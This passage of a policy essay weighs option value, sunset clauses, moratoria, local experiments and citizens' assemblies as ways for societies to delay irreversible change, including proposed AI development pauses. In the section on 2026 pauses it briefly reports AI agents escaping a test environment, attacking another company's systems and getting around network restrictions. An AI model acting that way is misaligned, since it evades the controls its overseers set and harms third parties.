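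Fisher defines option value as the average result of choosing with knowledge, minus the best result available to someone who knows only the averages. Here that is 10 − 0 = 10. He explains that waiting has value only if the district learns something it can still act on.

| What the district faces | Value of switching now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| It will certainly learn the truth in time | 4 | 10 |
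| It has a 40% chance of learning | 4 | 4 |
| It will learn nothing | 4 | 0 |
| It will learn, and could undo the switch for 10 | 19 | 10 |
| It will learn, and could undo the switch for 28 | 10 | 10 |
| It will learn, but waiting causes other losses of 8 | 4 | 2 |

The fourth row supports piecemeal change. If paying 10 would let the district avoid the whole loss of 40, it should switch, see what happens and switch back if necessary. Waiting becomes the better choice only when undoing the switch would cost more than 28. The district therefore doesn't have to know exactly where the point of no return is. It only needs a rough estimate of whether switching back would cost much more or much less than 28.

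This reasoning is most secure for all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it also applies to many other decisions, but that it fails for people who are very unwilling to let their standard of living vary over time. People seem able to follow it when the problem is clear. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversebility effect*, participants who expected more information chose more flexible positions. But they knew the information was coming, whereas a society whose values are drifting may not know there is anything to learn.

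### When waiting is not safe

Waiting often closes off options, although the calculation treats it as the choice that keeps everything open. If only a few elderly people still speak the local language, putting off a decision to record them may mean losing it for good. Parents also keep deciding which language to speak at home while the official decision is postponed. The district therefore has to estimate how hard it would be to reverse the effects of doing nothing, as well as those of switching. In the example, even a district that is sure to learn the truth should stop waiting if the delay would cause other losses of more than 6.

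The scores are a deeper problem, because someone has to decide that the bad outcome is worth −40. Suppose the parents score it at −40, but children who grow up without the language don't miss it and would score it at +10. By the children's scores, switching now is worth 29 and waiting only 15.

*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) extends option value to uncertainty about what people will want in future, and treats it as a strong reason for conservation. That helps if people's future wishes don't depend on what anyone does now. Here they do, because the switch leads the children to approve of it. Averaging the two generations' scores gives switching 16.5 and waiting 10. Averaging sounds like a fair compromise, but it would favour any change that is good at winning people over. The district can use option value to work out how much flexibility is worth under a given set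 of values, but not to decide which values to use.

### How the practical measures have worked

In 1965 the British Parliament abolished hanging for murder for a trial period, which would end in July 1970 unless both Houses voted to make abolition permanent. Most of the public still wanted hanging. In December 1969, after both sides had argued over four years of murder figures, MPs voted by 343 to 185 to keep abolition. This was a *sunset clause*, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it. It let Parliament try out a moral reform and gave opponents a fixed date on which to fight it.

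Sunset clauses have worked less well when the people reviewing a law did not know how officials were using it. In 2001 the US Congress set sixteen new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing one of the other two while most of the public did not know that the government was using it to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Congress ended that practice in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it.

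A sunset clause can also end a law that most people want. The American ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004, although polls found that about two-thirds of the public supported it. This is a good reason to prefer entrenchment for rules that protect people's ability to object, such as voting rights.

Forethought suggests that laws about advanced AI could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a certain number of years. If AI speeds up change, a review due in twenty years might come far too late, but one tied to computation would come sooner.

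Moratoria have had more varied results. In July 1974 a group of biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Seven months later, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. That pause was short partly because the organisers limited the agenda to safety and excluded the ethics of altering genes. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks.

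In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling and promised to consider new catch limits by 1990. The moratorium never ended. Some whale populations have since recovered, and the commission accepted a method for setting safe catches in 1994 but has never used it. Many people who once saw whales as a resource to manage had come to think that killing them was wrong. That may well be moral progress, but governments that had agreed to a pause for counting whales got a ban with no end date. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

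Some things can be learned only by trying them, so keeping rival arrangements going in different places can reveal what waiting cannot. If the school district switches a tenth of its schools and leaves the rest alone, the trial schools are worth 0.4 on average. If they reveal the truth, the other nine-tenths are worth 9, for a total of 9.4. This is much better than switching everywhere, and it doesn't depend on news arriving from elsewhere. Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, and for the next fifty years Americans in other states could check predictions of disaster against what had happened there.

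People have to be willing to learn from the comparison, though. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim studied how hundreds of policies spread between American states and found that since about 2000, states have mostly copied others with similar politics. Local variety can also protect terrible practices. American states' freedom to differ helped slavery and then segregation last, and the people who suffered most had the least chance to move somewhere better.

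American law has required extra scrutiny of steps that are hard to reverse since 1970, when the National Environmental Policy Act began requiring officials to list any irreversible commitments of resources before a major federal project. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that officials must consider a project's harm but need not avoid it. Agencies also exempt most small projects from full review, so the kind of loss that Odum described in the New England marshes often escapes it.

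Reviews can also delay steps that are easy to reverse. New York's plan to charge drivers who enter central Manhattan went through an environmental assessment of about 4,000 pages, although the city could stop charging if the plan failed. When reviews slow easily reversed steps as much as permanent ones, they protect existing arrangements, including those produced by earlier drift. A reviewer could avoid this by first estimating how hard a step would be to reverse, then quickly approving trials that are easy to undo.

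### Pauses that can be extended

MacAskill proposes a one-month pause in the most advanced AI development, which governments could extend repeatedly. This combines a moratorium with a sunset clause. He thinks the leading country could begin such a pause alone without losing its lead. The people deciding on each extension would know more than anyone does now and would have better AI to advise them. He suggests a similar approach to a world constitution. Delegates from every country would have a month to write one, and could adopt a version that lasted only a year while they kept negotiating. Even a little reflection might show the people in charge that they need more reflection.

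The reader who warned that opponents would see a slippery slope also thought that discussing extensions openly could make it harder to find allies for the first month, but did not recommend hiding the plan. The history of whaling shows that the opponents' fear is reasonable. A pause can change what people want, and those who agreed to it may then be unable to end it.

Two AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, though not to reflect on society's values. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks. In August, Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

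On 20 September another agent got around OpenAI's network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. The company stopped training its most advanced models until it had closed the gap and tested the repair, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). It resumed on 1 October, after eleven days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI has said that it may pause again, according to a Chinese news report, 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

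Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says the delay is meant to protect the model from theft and make it behave more reliably as intended, and that no incident prompted it. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. In early December 2026, it was too soon to know whether the company would do so.

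These pauses show that a single company can stop some of its work for a few weeks without waiting for others to agree. That gives only indirect support to MacAskill's claim about a leading country, whose government would have to stop all its developers at once. The pauses are even weaker evidence that short pauses grow into long ones. OpenAI kept one large run on hold beyond its first pause, but its second pause ended as soon as engineers had fixed a particular fault. Nobody can check whether a moral question is settled the way engineers can check whether a leak is closed. Competition also limits how far a company can extend a pause. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in six weeks.

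The argument about slippery slopes has already begun. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants slower progress but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. An opponent of a long slowdown can point to people who openly hope that a short pause will lead to one. Being clear about what would justify each extension, and letting the pause lapse otherwise, might reassure some of these opponents, but not those who expect the pause itself to change people's minds.

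### When the guardian of open options becomes the lock-in

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, fears that the world government needed to keep all options open might never give up power, partly because a small group could veto any proposal to end it. The whaling moratorium already works this way. Lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes, so any group with just over a quarter can keep it in place, no matter how many scientists think limited hunting would be safe.

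Reversing the default removes that veto. If a pause ends unless 60% of voters renew it, just over 40% can end it. But this answers only part of Hanson's objection. People who have grown up in a static world may think the pause is right and renew it every time, and an authority strong enough to stop change everywhere might also be strong enough to ignore the vote.

Some respondents quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* accept that an endless reflection would be bad but think the likely alternatives, such as AI destroying humanity, are worse. Another points out that most societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very little, so people may be better suited to a static world than Hanson thinks. But those societies changed slowly mainly because they were poor and had few new inventions. Keeping a society static when its members know how to change it would take far more force.

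Hanson allows that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to think about especially important decisions. His objection is therefore much weaker against a one-month pause, or a treaty that delays claims to other stars, than against a halt to all irreversible change. It gets stronger the longer a pause lasts and the more areas it covers.

### Convened reflection and piecemeal change compared

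Piecemeal reformers are good at noticing harms that people feel and still regard as harms. If a new bus timetable strands nurses after a night shift, someone complains within a week. Reformers are much worse at noticing the combined effect of many changes. A group convened to reflect can compare the present with a fixed baseline and ask whether anyone wanted the overall result, but it can examine only what its members think to ask about. The royal commission that worried about dust from cars was such a group, and it had no way to foresee the suburbs.

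The two approaches also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A council that closes one street to cars can open it again next month, without any agreement about what streets are for. Some changes, though, are possible only if everyone makes them together. A country cannot safely switch the side of the road it drives on through a series of small local experiments. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters rejected driving on the right, but parliament decided on the switch anyway in 1963, and the whole country changed sides early one morning in September 1967.

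Ireland convened a citizens' assembly to consider abortion. Abortion was already a crime in 1983, when about two-thirds of voters approved a constitutional amendment that protected the life of the unborn. After that, parliament could not legalise abortion in most cases without another referendum. In 2016 and 2017, the assembly's 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends hearing evidence and arguing about the issue, and 64% of those who voted on the central question favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. A referendum in 2018 removed the amendment, again by about two-thirds. This is good evidence that ordinary people can deliberate about values without a world government or a pause in everything else. It provides little evidence about whether such a body would notice a change that nobody was arguing about, because the Irish had been arguing about abortion for decades.

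When piecemeal change goes wrong, it usually meets little opposition, because few people are left who would object. A convened body is more likely to fail by getting many things wrong at once, or by writing something the public will not accept. In 2022, 62% of Chilean voters rejected a new constitution that an elected convention had spent a year drafting. That failure did little permanent damage because the old constitution stayed in force. A convention would be far more dangerous if it could make its conclusions permanent, for example by having an AI enforce them.

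The two approaches can therefore offset some of each other's weaknesses. Piecemeal change is the better default when a step is easy to reverse, because people can learn from the results and go back. Convened reflection is worth the effort when a step would be very hard to undo, or when going back would require many people to move together. The people convened should be able to order a trial or a delay, but not to make their own answer permanent.

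Someone still has to decide when to convene the panel, and the people who benefit from a gradual change have little reason to ask for it. Fourteen American states deal with this by automatically asking voters, every ten to twenty years, whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. None of the votes between 1985 and 2024 led to a convention. In 2017, 83% of New York voters rejected one after unions and other groups warned that it might take away existing rights. A panel that could only measure how far things had moved and order a temporary reversal would threaten those groups much less, and might be more likely to meet.
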